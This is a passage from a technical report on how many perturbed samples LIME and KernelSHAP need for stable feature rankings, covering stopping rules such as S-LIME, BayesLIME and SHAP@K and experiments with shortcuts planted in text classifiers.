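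r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true scores across features and E is the variance of the sampling error. Since E shrinks as 1/N, r/(1 − r) should grow in proportion to N. Between 2,000 and 8,000 samples it grew 2.9 times on both datasets instead of four times, so the model is somewhat optimistic. Even so, it implies that a correlation of 0.9 would take at least 42,000 samples for a Yelp review, or about 11 minutes of computing, and 23,000 for an MNLI pair. Much of that effort would go into ordering tokens near the bottom of the list.

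The choice of measure can also change which method looks more stable. Yang and colleagues tested Shapley value sampling, which averages each token's effect over randomly selected orders. On Yelp, Shapley value sampling with 25 orders had a higher Spearman correlation than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples (0.84 against 0.63), but its top-five lists shared fewer tokens (3.41 against 3.73).

The mean squared difference between two runs' scores was even more misleading. On Yelp it was 0.00 with 25 samples, where the rankings were almost unrelated, and 0.82 with 200 samples, where they agreed slightly better. The number of tokens probably explains this. With fewer samples than tokens, the software may give every token a small coefficient, so two runs' scores can be numerically close and still rank the tokens differently. When the number of samples is close to the number of tokens, as it would be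 with 200 samples and a review of nearly 200 tokens, the coefficients become very erratic.

### LIME on text and images

Burger and colleagues ran LIME on three BERT-style classifiers at sample sizes from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with one made at the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for sentences of about 11 tokens, 84% for symptom descriptions of about 29 and 71.5% for IMDB reviews of about 230. Larger samples brought diminishing returns, but for the IMDB reviews, small changes in sample size below about 4,000 still produced clearly different explanations. Burger and colleagues concluded that an earlier study that used 500 samples had greatly overestimated LIME's instability.

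This design makes it hard to determine the stability at any particular N. The 5,000-sample explanation also has sampling error, so a run with 1,000 samples should differ from it about as much as two runs with 1,667 samples differ from each other. Even a much larger run will differ from it at least as much as two runs with 10,000 samples would differ from each other. The curve therefore flattens even if the explanations are still improving. Comparing several seeds at the same N avoids this problem.

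In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran LIME repeatedly on one photograph, changing only the seed. ResNet-50, an image classifier, labelled the photograph "match stick" with a probability of 0.535, and LIME produced a visibly different map of the important regions each time. They also tested seven explanation methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and found that the average accuracy of the explanations did not show how much individual ones changed. Precision@k is also an average, so it can stay the same while individual results change. For example, a shortcut could reach the top k in 60 photographs out of 100 with every seed, but in a different 60 each time. Stability therefore has to be calculated for each input before averaging. Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations were less sensitive to their settings when the classifier had been trained to resist small changes to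 the pixels, so an N that is sufficient for one model may be too small for another.

Bora and colleagues documented sign flips between LIME runs. In their example, the image classifier Inception v3 recognised an Egyptian cat with probability 0.45. Some superpixels that LIME listed among the five strongest pieces of evidence for the cat in one run counted as evidence against it in another.

The standard-error rule predicts such flips for weak features. With s = 0.3 and N = 1,000, a superpixel with a true weight of 0.02 gets a negative score in about 15% of runs. Bora and colleagues measure this instability with the entropy of the sign, which is 0 when the sign never changes and 1 when both signs are equally common. For this superpixel, the entropy would be 0.6.

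SLICE makes LIME's explanations more stable in two ways. It blurs superpixels instead of blanking them out, which makes the model's output vary less, and it removes any superpixel whose weight changes sign under resampling. Over 20 runs on each of 100 photographs and with two classifiers, SLICE was significantly more consistent than LIME. However, removing unstable features is risky when searching for shortcuts. A weak shortcut may change sign only because N is too small, and SLICE would then drop it from the explanation. Blurring also tests how the model responds to a blurred patch rather than a blank one, and the blurred patch may still contain enough of the shortcut for the model to use it.

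### When the scores agree but the top three do not

The study by Hwang and colleagues covers tabular data and more recent software. They ran KernelSHAP five times per input, each time with a different random set of 100 background rows, and compared the runs in pairs. Their measures included the distance between the two lists of scores (the square root of the summed squared differences) and the top-3 Jaccard index. The figures below are for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables.

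| Dataset | Features | Pairs with a distance above the threshold | Pairs with different top-3 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0% | 49% |

The contrast partly reflects the thresholds. A distance counted as large only if it exceeded what one would expect from dividing a total score of 0.4 among the features at random, whereas any change in the top three counted as a disagreement. For Give Me Some Credit, the distance threshold works out to about 0.125, while random backgrounds typically gave explanations within 0.01 of the one based on all the training data. But the instability doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, because 43% of pairs on that dataset disagreed even about the most important feature. Only 6.7% of its borrowers had serious payment problems, and low predicted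 risks tend to leave small scores that lie close together, so a tiny change can reorder them.

One applicant in the German Credit data, whom the model gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk, illustrates selection frequency. Savings, checking account status, credit amount and credit history each reached the top three in three of five runs, loan duration in two and the number of existing credits in one. No two runs had the same top three. If savings were the suspected shortcut, a single run would have had about a 60% chance of placing it in the top three. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features reached the top three in at least four runs.

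A larger N would not have removed most of this instability. With ten features or fewer, the experiment's budget covered every possible mask, so the differences came from the background rows. Each set of rows leads to a slightly different explanation, even with unlimited perturbed samples. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top-3 sets from 49% to 19%. On German Credit, KernelSHAP tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible masks. Even when the background included all the training data, the top three differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks. Mask sampling probably caused these remaining differences, which are the ones that more perturbed samples could reduce.

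Hwang and colleagues also tested KernelSHAP on a medical dataset with 278 features, setting it to keep only ten, as the SHAP package now does by default. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs. With so many features tied at zero, the Spearman correlation would depend heavily on how the software orders ties.

### Stability and accuracy

An explainer that always listed the words in alphabetical order would score perfectly on every measure in this section. Conti and colleagues note that their own measure can reach its maximum for an explainer whose scores are unrelated to the model. Fixing the random seed similarly inflates the scores, because every run then repeats the same sampling error.

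Methods that people use in practice can vary less between runs and still be much further from the explanation they are supposed to approximate. For example, Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP varied much less between runs when they replaced its background data with a small number of cluster averages found by K-means. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the background was a random sample of rows.

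Yang and colleagues train a second model to predict Shapley values directly, so they need no sampling at explanation time. This makes explanations up to 60 times faster and identical on every run. If the second model has learned to underestimate a shortcut's importance, every run will repeat the error, so comparing runs won't reveal it.

Low stability doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong either. In the three-word model above, b and c have the same limit score, so chance decides which of them takes second place. The top two are a and b in half the runs and a and c in the other half, so the average top-2 Jaccard index is about 0.67 however many samples LIME uses. The top-3 index would be 1 if the model ignored every other word in the text.

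Stability is therefore worth calculating for several values of k. Conti and colleagues did this for LIME on customer churn data. The top four features were clearly separated from the rest in about 30% of cases, and the top six in about 60%. Someone who checked only the top four might have kept adding samples to order nearly equal features, when including two more features would often have given a stable list.

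## Using a stopping rule to set the sample size

A stopping rule starts with a modest N and adds perturbed samples until the result passes a test. Easy inputs get a few hundred samples, and hard ones get many thousands. Some rules test the order of the features, and others test the precision of each weight.

### S-LIME: testing each selection

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) adds a test to a version of LIME that selects features with LASSO, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty, every weight is zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the surrogate one at a time, and their order of entry is their ranking. The first to enter is the feature most strongly correlated with the model's output, and each later one is the feature most strongly correlated with the residual at that point.

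Suppose S-LIME starts with n = 1,000 perturbed samples. At each selection it multiplies every remaining feature's standardised value by the residual, averages the products over the samples, and compares the two highest averages, c₁ and c₂. The selection stands if

c₁ − c₂ > Zα · √(2v/n)

where v is the variance of the difference between the two products, and Zα is the normal cut-off for an error rate α (1.645 for 5%). The 2 appears because the test concerns whether a fresh sample of the same size would have the same leader, and both samples contain sampling error. A gap that passes is at least 2.33 times its own standard error.

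If the test fails, S-LIME estimates p, the chance that a fresh sample would reverse the two candidates, and enlarges the sample to

n' = n · (Zα / Zp)²

For p = 0.20, Zp is 0.84, so n' is 1,000 × (1.645/0.84)², or about 3,800. The software can keep the first 1,000 samples and query the model on another 2,800, then restart from the first selection. The increase depends heavily on p.

| Estimated chance of a reversal at n = 1,000 | New sample size n' |
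|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 |
| 20% | 3,820 |
| 30% | 9,840 |
| 40% | 42,200 |

These sizes are rough because they assume the observed gap is the true one. Even if it is, n' puts the expected result exactly at the cut-off, so the next test still fails about half the time.

The user also caps the number of samples. When n' exceeds the cap, S-LIME draws the maximum number allowed and makes its selections without testing them. The resulting list looks just like one that passed every test, so logging which runs reached the cap is worthwhile.

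The 5% error rate applies to each selection separately. If five selections each barely pass, a fresh sample would reproduce all five about 77% of the time. The test also compares only the two leading candidates, although a third could overtake both. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that compares the leader with every remaining feature, but they saw no loss of performance from testing only the top two.

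### What S-LIME achieved in 2021

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 samples and S-LIME with a higher cap on samples, 20 times each on the same input. They tested a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements and a small recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 variables recorded over 24 hours. LIME treats those recordings as 600 features. The table gives the Jaccard index for the first feature alone and for the top five.

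| Input | S-LIME's cap | Top 1: LIME | Top 1: S-LIME | Top 5: LIME | Top 5: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tumour | 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Average of 50 tumours | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis, first patient | 100,000 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis, second patient | 100,000 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Average of 50 sepsis cases | 100,000 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

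For the single tumour, LIME's top two features were always the same pair, so an index of 0.61 means that one of them came first in 15 runs and the other in 5. S-LIME removed that variation. Its remaining instability was in fifth place, where an index of 0.85 means that one feature appeared in 14 runs and another in 6. The average tumour was much easier to explain consistently, and S-LIME improved its top-five index only from 0.80 to 0.84.

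In the sepsis experiment, where the results look more impressive, LIME had fewer than two samples per feature, while S-LIME could use up to a hundred times as many. The comparison therefore shows that more samples make the ranking more stable, but not that the stopping rule beats a fixed N with similar compute. The rule's advantage is that it can stop early on easy inputs.

The required N also depended on the model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the random forest with a support-vector machine trained on the same tumour data, LIME's top-five index was 0.18 at 1,000 samples, and S-LIME's reached 0.67 with a cap of 100,000 samples.

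Some of this instability comes from LASSO. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with a noise-free linear model with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.70. With 1,000 samples, about 20% of runs still put the second and third features in the wrong order. When LASSO selects the second feature, the residual still contains much of the other features' effects, which act as noise in the comparison. An ordinary regression on all three features would recover the weights exactly from a handful of samples.

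Anyone who ranks features by their weights in a full regression, as this report has assumed, should test the gap between those weights instead. With coin-flip masks, requiring a fresh run to agree on the ranking doubles the N from the earlier formula. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the gap is 0.05, N rises from about 780 to about 1,560.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP: testing the width of an interval

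Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, added error bars to LIME and KernelSHAP by treating the surrogate as a Bayesian regression. The new versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, keep the original weights as their central estimates and give each one a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with a stated probability if the regression's assumptions hold. Calculating the intervals takes no further model queries.

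For example, one model was trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would be rearrested. When its prediction for one defendant was explained with 100 perturbed samples, the intervals for the leading features' importance overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 samples, the feature "Female" was clearly first. An auditor worried about the model's use of sex would not have gotten a firm answer from 100 samples.

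The same calculation predicts how many more samples a run needs, which Slack and colleagues call perturbations-to-go:

G = 4e² / ( w̄ · (W/z)² ) − S

Here S is the number of samples already drawn, w̄ is their average weight, and e² is the average of the weighted squared residuals. W is the desired precision, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Dividing e² by w̄ gives the residual variance s², so the formula amounts to the standard-error rule 2s/√N, solved for N.

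Take a first run of 200 samples with w̄ = 0.5 and e² = 0.045, which makes s equal to 0.3. For W = 0.05, the total comes to about 553 samples, so G is about 353. Two details can easily lead to a wrong answer:

- Slack and colleagues describe W as the width of the interval, but in the formula it works out as half the width. The 553 samples give a weight to within ±0.05. An interval with a total width of 0.05 takes about 2,213.
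- They call e² a sum of squared errors, but their definition divides it by the number of samples. Using the undivided sum would make the total 200 times too large in this example.

The derivation assumes coin-flip masks, but LIME samples and weights text differently, so the total for text should be roughly doubled. The derivation also assumes that the sample weights add up to a large number. With a very narrow kernel, they may add up to only about 1, which makes the formula unreliable.

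To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues ran BayesLIME and BayesSHAP with 100 samples and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the weights from a run with 10,000 samples. Across two tabular datasets, four ImageNet classes and seven handwritten digits, BayesLIME's intervals contained those weights 91% to 97% of the time. BayesSHAP's ranged from 88% to 98%, so its intervals were sometimes too narrow.

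In a test of the formula on 100 images of the digit 4, starting from 200 samples, the intervals came out close to the requested widths. But at the stricter settings, the number of extra samples ranged from 200 to 20,000 per image, even though the model and the digit were the same, so no single N would have suited every image.

BayesSHAP can test whether KernelSHAP has converged, since KernelSHAP alone gives scores without error bars. The coverage of BayesSHAP's intervals is uneven, so a few repeated runs are a sensible check. The test is unnecessary when KernelSHAP tries every mask. BayesSHAP would still report intervals in that case, because it treats the surrogate's misfit as random noise.

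### Order or precision

Precise weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking two features reliably. Suppose again that s = 0.3. With 100 samples, each weight is uncertain by about ±0.12, but a feature with a weight of 0.6 will almost certainly rank above one with a weight of 0.2. With 553 samples, each weight is known to within ±0.05, but features with weights of 0.20 and 0.17 could easily appear in the wrong order.

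For a suspected shortcut, an interval is often more useful than a rank because it puts an upper bound on the feature's weight, which a test of feature order does not. If the interval for a hospital's name runs from −0.01 to 0.03, the weight LIME would give the name with unlimited samples is very probably no more than 0.03, wherever the name ranks.

However, establishing the order of two weights by waiting for their intervals to separate takes twice as many samples as testing the difference between them. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the weights is 3.9 standard errors of a single weight, whereas a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at 2.8.

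### Near-ties

The sample size needed to order two features grows with the inverse square of the gap between their weights, so no sample size can order two features with equal weights. A precision rule still stops, because the width of an interval doesn't depend on the gap. An order rule like S-LIME runs to its cap unless chance produces a large enough gap in the estimated weights. With two tied features and 1,000 samples, a typical first test gives an n' of about 12,000, which is above the cap of 10,000 that Zhou and colleagues used for the tumour data.

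Ties are likely when looking for spurious features, because a model's shortcut may be a pair of words that work only together. Both words then have the same limit score, as b and c did in the three-word model. S-LIME would keep adding samples to decide which comes first, although the order doesn't matter to someone looking for the shortcut.

To report a tie, an analyst has to choose the smallest gap that matters before the run. Suppose that gap is 0.03 and the observed difference between two features is 0.004. At N = 10,000 and s = 0.3, the 95% interval for the true difference is roughly −0.013 to 0.021. The whole interval lies within ±0.03, so the two features are tied for practical purposes. At N = 1,000 the interval would be about −0.05 to 0.06, which is too wide to establish either an order or a tie. If the tied features fall on either side of the list's cutoff, for example in fifth and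 sixth place, the simplest solution is to show both.

### Testing only who belongs in the top k

When someone reads a list of the top five features, the order of the features matters less than which ones are listed. SHAP@K, which Kariyappa and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore samples only until it can separate the top k features from the rest. It finds the feature inside the current top k and the feature outside it whose confidence intervals overlap most, samples those two again, and repeats until no such overlap exceeds a tolerance ε. With a chosen probability, every listed feature then has a Shapley value no more than ε below the true kth-highest value, and every omitted feature has one no more than ε above it. Ties within the list don't delay stopping, and a tie at the boundary delays it only until the intervals are narrow enough to overlap by at most ε.

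Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) combined this rule with a more efficient sampler in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*. Their method, CMCS@K, needed 9% to 25% fewer model evaluations than the original in ten tests with 10 to 20 features.

For a film-review model with 14 features, a tolerance of 0.0005 and 99% confidence, the average number of evaluations still ranged from about 447,000 to 3.35 million, depending on the algorithm. But 14 features have only 16,384 possible masks, so evaluating each mask once would have given the exact Shapley values with less than a twenty-seventh as many evaluations as the lowest average. The number of possible masks, 2^d for d features, is therefore worth calculating before starting any stopping rule.

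For longer inputs, trying every mask is impossible, and the tolerance ε becomes the main control on the number of samples. Near a tie, this number varies with the inverse square of ε, so raising ε tenfold to 0.005 might take about a hundredth as many samples. Individual inputs can also differ widely from the average, so a cap is still necessary.

The guarantee applies to the features with the highest signed Shapley values. A word that counts strongly against the predicted class has a large negative value, so it would be left out. Kolpaczki and colleagues leave ranking by absolute value to future work.

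*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests for finished runs that check whether the top K features, and their order, are statistically reliable. It also proposes two sampling algorithms that find the top K with a bounded error rate, and evaluates its methods on SHAP and LIME.

### Getting more from each query

Any of these rules can stop sooner if the sampling method leaves less error for the same number of queries. Paired sampling is one such method that adds little computation. It follows each mask with its opposite, so that every feature is on in one and off in the other. In the three-word model f = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2bc, the opposite masks 110 and 001 give 0.7 and 0.1. If every sample has equal weight, any three of the four possible pairs, six queries in all, give the exact limit weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 for a, b and c. Four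 masks drawn without pairing could give a weight for a anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

Pairing works here because the error comes from an interaction between two words. That interaction affects a mask and its opposite equally, so it cancels out. Interactions among three words don't cancel. The method suits KernelSHAP, which gives a mask and its opposite the same weight. LIME gives less weight to the mask that keeps fewer words, so the cancellation is only partial.

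Stratified sampling draws a set number of masks of each size. In tests by Kolpaczki and colleagues, a stratified method found the top features more accurately than their own method when explaining a model's overall accuracy, but not when explaining single predictions.

Their own sampler, CMCS, draws one mask and switches each feature in turn, so d + 1 queries give a comparison for all d features. Because every feature is tested against the same background, the errors tend to be positively correlated and partly cancel when two features are compared. If the errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, ordering the two features takes half as many samples as it would with independent errors. At a fixed budget, a version of CMCS that concentrates on uncertain features was mostly about as good as KernelSHAP at finding the top three. The top-k methods' lists are not much more accurate, so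 their main benefit is the guarantee.

BayesLIME can also choose its own masks, favouring those where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On ImageNet photographs, Slack and colleagues found that masks chosen this way brought the explanation within a set distance of the 10,000-sample explanation after 300 queries, compared with more than 450 for random masks.

*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) uses no random sampling. It switches off one superpixel at a time, then groups of adjoining superpixels, and keeps a perturbed sample only if the model's probability for the class stays above a threshold. Because no step is random, it gave the same explanation in every run on chest X-rays.

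The threshold could hide a strong shortcut. If removing a hospital's marker from an X-ray pushes the probability below the threshold, the algorithm discards that sample and never switches the marker off again. The remaining samples all contain the marker, so the surrogate cannot estimate its weight. MindfulLIME's highlighted regions matched radiologists' annotations better than LIME's did, but a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a marker should match those annotations poorly.

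Counting only the samples MindfulLIME keeps also overstates its saving in queries, because it queries the model for the samples it discards too. With 49 superpixels, it kept an average of 173 samples, but a run took 14.5 seconds, compared with 11.6 seconds for LIME with 1,000 samples.

### What a passed test certifies

All the stopping rules for random samplers test whether an explanation agrees with the one that unlimited samples would give. Slack and colleagues checked whether their intervals contained the "true" weights, but they computed those weights with the same method, using 10,000 samples. A run can therefore pass every test even when the spurious feature the model relies on is not among the explanation's top ten features.

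*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), on using Shapley values to decide which pieces of context to keep, separates the two kinds of error in a formula. A trained model stands in for the true value of each combination of pieces. With M random orders of n pieces, values between 0 and B, and a risk of failure δ, the error in each score is at most

B · √( 2 ln(2n/δ) / M ) + 2ε

where ε is now the largest error of the trained model. For 20 pieces, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the first term is about 0.037 at M = 10,000 and 0.004 at M = 1,000,000. The second stays at 0.04. The bound can therefore never guarantee the order of two pieces whose true scores differ by less than 0.08.

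LIME has no such formula for the distance between its limit explanation and the model's actual rule. BayesLIME estimates how badly the linear surrogate fits, and as N grows that estimate settles at the surrogate's remaining error instead of shrinking to zero. A large value indicates that the weights leave out much of what the model does, however narrow their intervals. An explanation with a small value can still be misleading, because BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably still vulnerable, as Slack and colleagues acknowledge, to a known attack on LIME and SHAP in which a biased model recognises perturbed samples and hides its bias on them.

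## Testing precision on shortcuts planted in the data

Measuring how often a converged explanation leaves out the feature a model relies on requires a model with a known shortcut. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers, then ran LIME on them with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 perturbed samples. The models are old (the final version of the paper appeared in December 2022), but the experiment still seems to be the most direct evidence on how the number of samples affects the chance of finding a shortcut.

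### The procedure

1. Choose a type of shortcut and the tokens that will form it.
2. Copy random examples from the original dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set each label as the shortcut dictates. Add enough of these synthetic examples to make the dataset 20% larger. Build a separate test set that consists only of synthetic examples.
3. Train two models of the same architecture, one on the mixed data and one on the original data.
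4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data relies on the shortcut.
5. Explain that model's predictions on the synthetic test set, and score the rankings by precision@k (the share of the k shortcut tokens in the top k) and mean rank (how far down the list one must read to cover them all).

Bastings and colleagues tested three types of shortcut. A single-token shortcut is one invented token that determines the label, so a text containing #0 belongs to class 0 and a text containing #1 belongs to class 1. In a token-in-context shortcut, #0 and #1 determine the label only if the text also contains another special token. In an ordered pair, the text contains both tokens, and the first one determines the label.

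Bastings and colleagues illustrate an ordered pair with the invented words "zeroa" and "onea". The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the label 0, for negative, because "zeroa" comes first. Without "onea", the review keeps its original positive label. The training data for the two-token shortcuts also include ordinary examples with only one of the special tokens and an unchanged label, to discourage the model from treating any strange token as a sign that an example is synthetic.

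Step 4 checks the accuracy of two models on the synthetic test set. The model trained on the mixed data should score nearly 100%, which shows that it learned the shortcut. The model trained on the original data should score about 50%, the same as guessing, which shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. In the experiments, the mixed-data models scored at least 99.7% on every synthetic test set, and the original-data models scored 50%. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three types.

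The test may count some correct explanations as wrong, because the planted label often agrees with the rest of the text. If a glowing review contains a shortcut for "positive", removing the shortcut may hardly change the prediction, so a low score for it would be correct. In a balanced dataset, about half the synthetic examples are like this. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

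The check is weaker for the token-in-context shortcut. Every text in that synthetic test set contains both tokens, so a model that ignored the context token and used only #0 and #1 would also score 100%. Anyone repeating the test can rule this out by adding a test set whose texts each contain only one of the two tokens. A model that learned the full rule should classify those texts by their ordinary content.

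### LIME with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 samples

Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in sequence) on each of three datasets with each type of shortcut. SST2 contains short film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average, and the reviews in IMDB are about ten times longer. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments of varying length, 9% of them toxic. The table gives LIME's precision when it replaces removed tokens with UNK, the token for an unknown word.

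| Dataset and shortcut | BERT, N = 100 | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 3,000 | LSTM, N = 100 | LSTM, 1,000 | LSTM, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
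| IMDB, token in context | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 improved precision in all 18 cases, but increasing it again to 3,000 never improved precision by more than 0.03. The second increase should have a smaller effect, because it is only threefold and the first is tenfold. If precision rose in proportion to the fall in sampling error, the first increase would improve it about five times as much as the second. For BERT, the first increase improved it nearly twelve times as much, so precision was levelling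 off faster than sampling error alone would explain.

Precision leveled off at a value that depended mostly on the type of shortcut. With 3,000 samples, LIME found BERT's single-token shortcuts 99% of the time, but its average precision for both kinds of two-token shortcut was only about 0.75. Someone who tested LIME only on single-token shortcuts would conclude that 1,000 samples give nearly perfect results, which is not true for two-token shortcuts.

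For a single strong token, even 100 samples gave a precision of 0.91 on IMDB, although most of its reviews have more than 100 tokens. This fits the earlier estimate for long texts. But text length alone doesn't determine how many samples are enough. On Toxicity, whose comments are typically shorter than IMDB's reviews, 100 samples missed BERT's single-token shortcut a third of the time.

For the token-in-context shortcut on Toxicity, using thirty times as many samples raised precision for BERT only from 0.54 to 0.59, which is little better than finding one token of the pair in every comment. For the LSTM, precision on the same dataset and type of shortcut rose from 0.58 to 0.85. A sample size chosen using one model may therefore be wrong for another, even if both have learned the same rule from the same data.

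### What the mean rank adds

Using more samples can improve precision without making the whole shortcut easier to find in LIME's ranked list. For BERT with the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, precision rose from 0.62 to 0.77 between 100 and 3,000 samples, but the mean rank went from 94 to 97. LIME usually ranked one of the two shortcut tokens near the top but, in many reviews, ranked the other far down the list.

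A rough calculation shows how both figures can be right. Suppose at least one of the two tokens always reaches the top two. A precision of 0.62 then means both get there in 24% of reviews. For the mean rank to be 94, the missing token must average about place 120 in the other 76%. At 3,000 samples, both tokens reach the top two in 54% of reviews, but the missing token averages about place 210 in the other 46%.

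So the additional samples moved the second token to the top in more reviews and further down in the rest. Judging by where a random ranking puts a single token, the reviews average roughly 240 tokens in the LSTM's version. BERT's version is probably somewhat longer because BERT splits rare words into pieces. Place 120 is therefore around the middle of the ranking, where an ignored token would tend to end up, and place 210 is well below it.

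One possible explanation is that LIME gives the second token a negative score in those reviews, which would put it near the bottom of the signed ranking that Bastings and colleagues use. The averages can't confirm this, but it is easy to check in a new test by also ranking the same scores by absolute value, which needs no more queries.

In other cases, precision and rank improved together. When LIME deleted tokens from the Toxicity comments instead of replacing them, precision for the LSTM's token-in-context shortcut rose from 0.69 to 0.96. The mean rank fell from 9 to 2, the best possible value for a pair of tokens, so a user could reconstruct the rule from the top of the list.

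### Choosing what replaces a removed word

LIME can remove a token by replacing it with UNK, replacing it with MASK (the token BERT learned to fill in during its original training), or deleting it. Bastings and colleagues tried all three on BERT. The table gives the precision of each at N = 3,000 and, for comparison, that of the gradient norm, which uses no perturbed samples.

| Dataset and shortcut | LIME, UNK | LIME, MASK | LIME, deletion | Gradient norm |
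|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity, single token | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
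| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The choice of replacement sometimes mattered much more than N. For the token-in-context shortcut on SST2, UNK had a precision of 0.80 with 100 samples, while MASK and deletion had 0.62 and 0.63 with 3,000. Across all nine cases, UNK averaged 0.82 with 1,000 samples, compared with 0.76 for deletion with 3,000.

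Bastings and colleagues suggest that UNK works better than MASK because BERT is exposed to UNK while it is trained on the classification task. MASK doesn't appear in that stage of training, so the model's response to it may be erratic. However, deletion was slightly better than UNK for all three shortcuts on IMDB, and for the LSTM the two had nearly the same average at 3,000 samples.

These replacements also change what the scores mean, because each represents the word's absence differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all such methods make assumptions and that studies should report them along with the ranking. For LIME, studies should report the replacement token, and a value of N chosen with one replacement should be tested again with another.

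*LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces words with fluent substitutes instead of deleting them at random, and reports ROC-AUC scores 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's on sentiment, toxicity and syntax tasks. ROC-AUC measures how well the whole ranking separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, so the result doesn't show how much precision@k would improve. It still supports the finding that the way a method alters the text can limit its accuracy, however many samples it uses.

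### The gradient norm as a comparison

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in a token. The model represents each token as a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base). The method calculates the derivative of the output with respect to each number and takes the length of the resulting vector as the token's score. This requires one forward and one backward pass through the network instead of thousands of queries. It uses no random sampling, so there is no N to choose.

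On BERT, its precision averaged 0.98 and ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. In the worst case, the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, the mean rank still rounded to 2, so a token that missed the top two must usually have ranked just below them. These results are also some evidence that BERT responded to both tokens of each pair, and that LIME's lower precision was not simply due to the model ignoring one of them.

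Part of the gradient norm's advantage may come from ignoring signs. A token that strongly affects the output gets a high score whichever class it favours, whereas it can end up last in the signed LIME rankings. The gradient norm is therefore useful for finding suspicious tokens, but it doesn't show which label they support.

The method did much worse on the LSTM, with an average precision of about 0.61, compared with 0.85 for LIME with 3,000 samples. It found the single-token shortcut on Toxicity only 37% of the time. Small changes to the calculation can also greatly reduce its precision. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the derivatives instead of taking the vector's length, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46.

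Integrated gradients, another method in the comparison, averages gradients at many steps between a blank input and the real one. The number of steps is its equivalent of LIME's sample count. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 barely changed precision in most cases, but the choice of blank input had a large effect. For BERT's single-token shortcut on IMDB, precision was 0.28 with padding tokens as the blank input, 0.59 with zeros and 0.99 with MASK.

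Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm over LIME for a BERT classifier whose gradients are available. LIME is still an option when someone can only query the model, and it did better than the gradient norm on the LSTM. When both methods are possible, running the gradient norm first takes very little compute, and a token that it ranks first but LIME ranks fiftieth is worth checking.

### How far the results carry over

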